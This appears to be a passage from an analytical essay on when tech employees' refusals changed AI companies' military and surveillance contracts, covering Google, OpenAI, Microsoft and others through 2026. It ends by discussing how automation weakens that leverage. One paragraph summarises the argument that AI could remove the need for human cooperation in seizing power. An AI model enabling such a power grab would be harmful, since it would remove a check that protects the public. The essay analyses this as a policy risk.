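The joint letter of February 2026 is a useful test of narrow demands because employees of OpenAI and Google signed the same text. It opposed only domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. OpenAI wrote part of the demand into its contract, while Google signed weaker terms two months later, so the wording of the demand cannot explain the difference. OpenAI was losing customers when it changed its terms, whereas a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google seemed to hope people had moved on.

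A narrow demand worked quickly in April 2018, when some 50 academics refused to collaborate with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed it was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. However, the academics were outsiders, and KAIST could satisfy them with a statement. The Maven letter demanded much more, and Google granted part of it. A demand's narrowness probably has more effect on how much of it a company can grant than on whether the company grants anything.

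Outside pressure has a better record. Google in 2018, Microsoft in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 all made concessions while facing damaging press coverage or angry customers. Amazon's staff achieved little against the sale of facial recognition to police until such pressure grew. Boag and colleagues count about 500 signatures on the employees' letter of June 2018, which came a month after a similar request from civil rights groups. Amazon did not pause sales to police until the protests of 2020, at first for one year and later indefinitely. But several years of protest over Nimbus have shown that publicity can also fail.

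Executives have said that scarce staff have power. *Activism by the AI Community* quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, advising researchers in 2019 to "vote with their feet" and adding that there were not enough of them to go around. But skilled staff were also scarce in most of the cases where dissent failed, including at DeepMind. Scarcity gives employees leverage only if managers believe they will leave. In a small British survey cited in the same paper, 16 percent of people in AI said they had left a company over products they thought harmful, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers. But only four people at Google are publicly known by name to have resigned over its military contracts in 2026, although the BBC reported that others had left or were preparing to, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

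Employee refusal seems more likely to change a contract when the executives who decide are themselves divided. Google's top executives were wavering in 2018. In 2026 more than 20 directors and vice presidents openly signed the letter, and the chief scientist had publicly criticised mass surveillance, but Google still signed the contract. At OpenAI the chief executive had endorsed the red lines, so employees could hold him to his word. This condition is hard to use for prediction because outsiders usually learn that executives were divided only after those executives have changed course.

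Rival suppliers make it easier for a government to let a company leave, as happened with Maven, but they also give the company's managers an excuse to stay. Nolan points out that in 2026 Google could say it was hardly the only company to accept the Pentagon's terms. A supplier with few rivals can bargain for better terms, as OpenAI did in the days after the Pentagon banned Anthropic. It also has more reason to fear that the government will force it to do the work, as the Pentagon had threatened to do to Anthropic that same week. Employees of a company with many rivals can therefore hope to get it out of the work, but they have little chance of changing how the government does it.

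Of these conditions, outside pressure combined with a way to give in without losing much fits the cases best. Google in 2018, Microsoft in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 had both. Nimbus drew plenty of pressure but offered no such way out. In 2026, Google faced less public scrutiny than OpenAI and had more to lose by refusing.

### How far the evidence goes

Ten cases are too few to establish when refusal changes a contract. Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, so several explanations will always fit. The conditions also tend to occur together. In 2018 Google had scarce staff, bad press, wavering executives, an expiring contract and a relaxed government, and no other case differs from Google's in only one respect.

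The cases are also famous ones. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan drew on an archive of more than 300 collective actions by technology workers, built mainly from English-language news. Seven American companies accounted for 58 percent of those actions. Only 25 of the actions up to 2020 concerned AI, and ten of those targeted particular contracts. Counts differ even for the well-known Maven letter, which had 5,000 signatures according to this archive and 4,000 according to Boag and colleagues.

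Such archives omit successes and failures that never became public. Executives may decline to bid for a contract because they expect employees to object, or an engineer may complain to her manager and then drop the matter. Omitting the successes makes dissent look weaker than it is, while omitting the failures makes it look stronger, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

### Four results that people confuse

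People who disagree about whether a protest succeeded often have different results in mind. The contract may end or continue on different terms, or the work may move to another supplier. The company may also become more secretive, which makes the next protest harder.

| Case | Did the contract or service end? | Did the terms change? | Did the work move elsewhere? | Did the company become more secretive? |
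|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven | Yes, at expiry | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft, Unit 8200 | In part | No, it enforced existing terms | Reportedly | No, it published findings |
| Yandex news | Yandex sold it | No | Yes, to VK | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes, to OpenAI and others | No |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | No | No, it published extracts |
| Google, classified work | No | No | No | Yes |

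An employee who objects to working for a customer at all will judge these results differently from one who objects only to certain uses. Campaigners also tend to overstate how long a result lasted. Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign* credits the Maven protest with deterring Google from other Pentagon deals until 2026, but Google was already seeking a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract by late 2021. *Activism by the AI Community* quotes a 2018 email from two Google employees who were organising against a censored search engine for China only months after Maven. They called relying on staff to fight each bad project "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

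There is fairly strong evidence that Google became more secretive. Google closed many internal mailing lists after Maven. In 2026, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, the closest it came to announcing the classified contract was a note in the middle of an internal newsletter. The note endorsed the "lawful use of AI" without mentioning a deal. Nolan's source at DeepMind said that some colleagues had not heard of the protest letter.

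Protest only partly explains companies' secrecy about this work. Google agreed to restrict publicity about Maven in 2017, before anyone objected, and classified work requires some secrecy anyway. Microsoft became more open after its own dispute.

### What automation does to leverage

Employees' leverage depends on the company needing them, and AI is taking over much of their work. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic estimates, based on ratings by its models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

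*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove a check on people who try to seize power. They have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems can do the work of these people, that check disappears. Selling a model to an elected government is very different from a coup, but a similar check operates inside companies. In 2018 nine engineers at Google delayed a security feature by refusing to build it. Today a manager could give much of that work to a model and ask one willing engineer to review the result.

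Automation would also mean fewer witnesses. Journalists learned about the Maven and Unit 8200 work partly from people inside the companies. If three people can do a job that once took thirty, fewer people are in a position to notice what the work is for, and management can choose them more easily. An AI system might refuse a task, but the customer can ask for a version that rarely does.

The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan thought that automation was already reducing the industry's workforce and making it harder to mount a protest like the one against Maven. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, said that companies want to redirect money into AI and believe it may replace engineers. Alphabet's workforce, however, more than doubled between 2018 and 2026. In the first quarter of 2026 the company spent $3.5 billion more on research and development than a year earlier, and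 it attributes $2.5 billion of the increase to employees' pay.

Those figures are also consistent with the opposite view, that a few scarce researchers now matter more than ever. If one person directs the work of many AI agents, a company loses more when that person leaves for a competitor, particularly while developers are only months apart in capability. Alex Turner based his campaign at DeepMind on this idea when he placed his hopes in Jeff Dean.

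Both views may be right about different people. Ordinary engineers probably have less leverage when they refuse work than they did in 2018, even if thousands of them sign a letter, while leading researchers may have more. But leverage held by so few people is fragile, because a company can pay them to stay and they may not share their colleagues' objections. It may also be temporary. Anthropic's engineers still direct and review what Claude writes, but if AI comes to lead most of the research as well, even the best researchers will become easier to replace.
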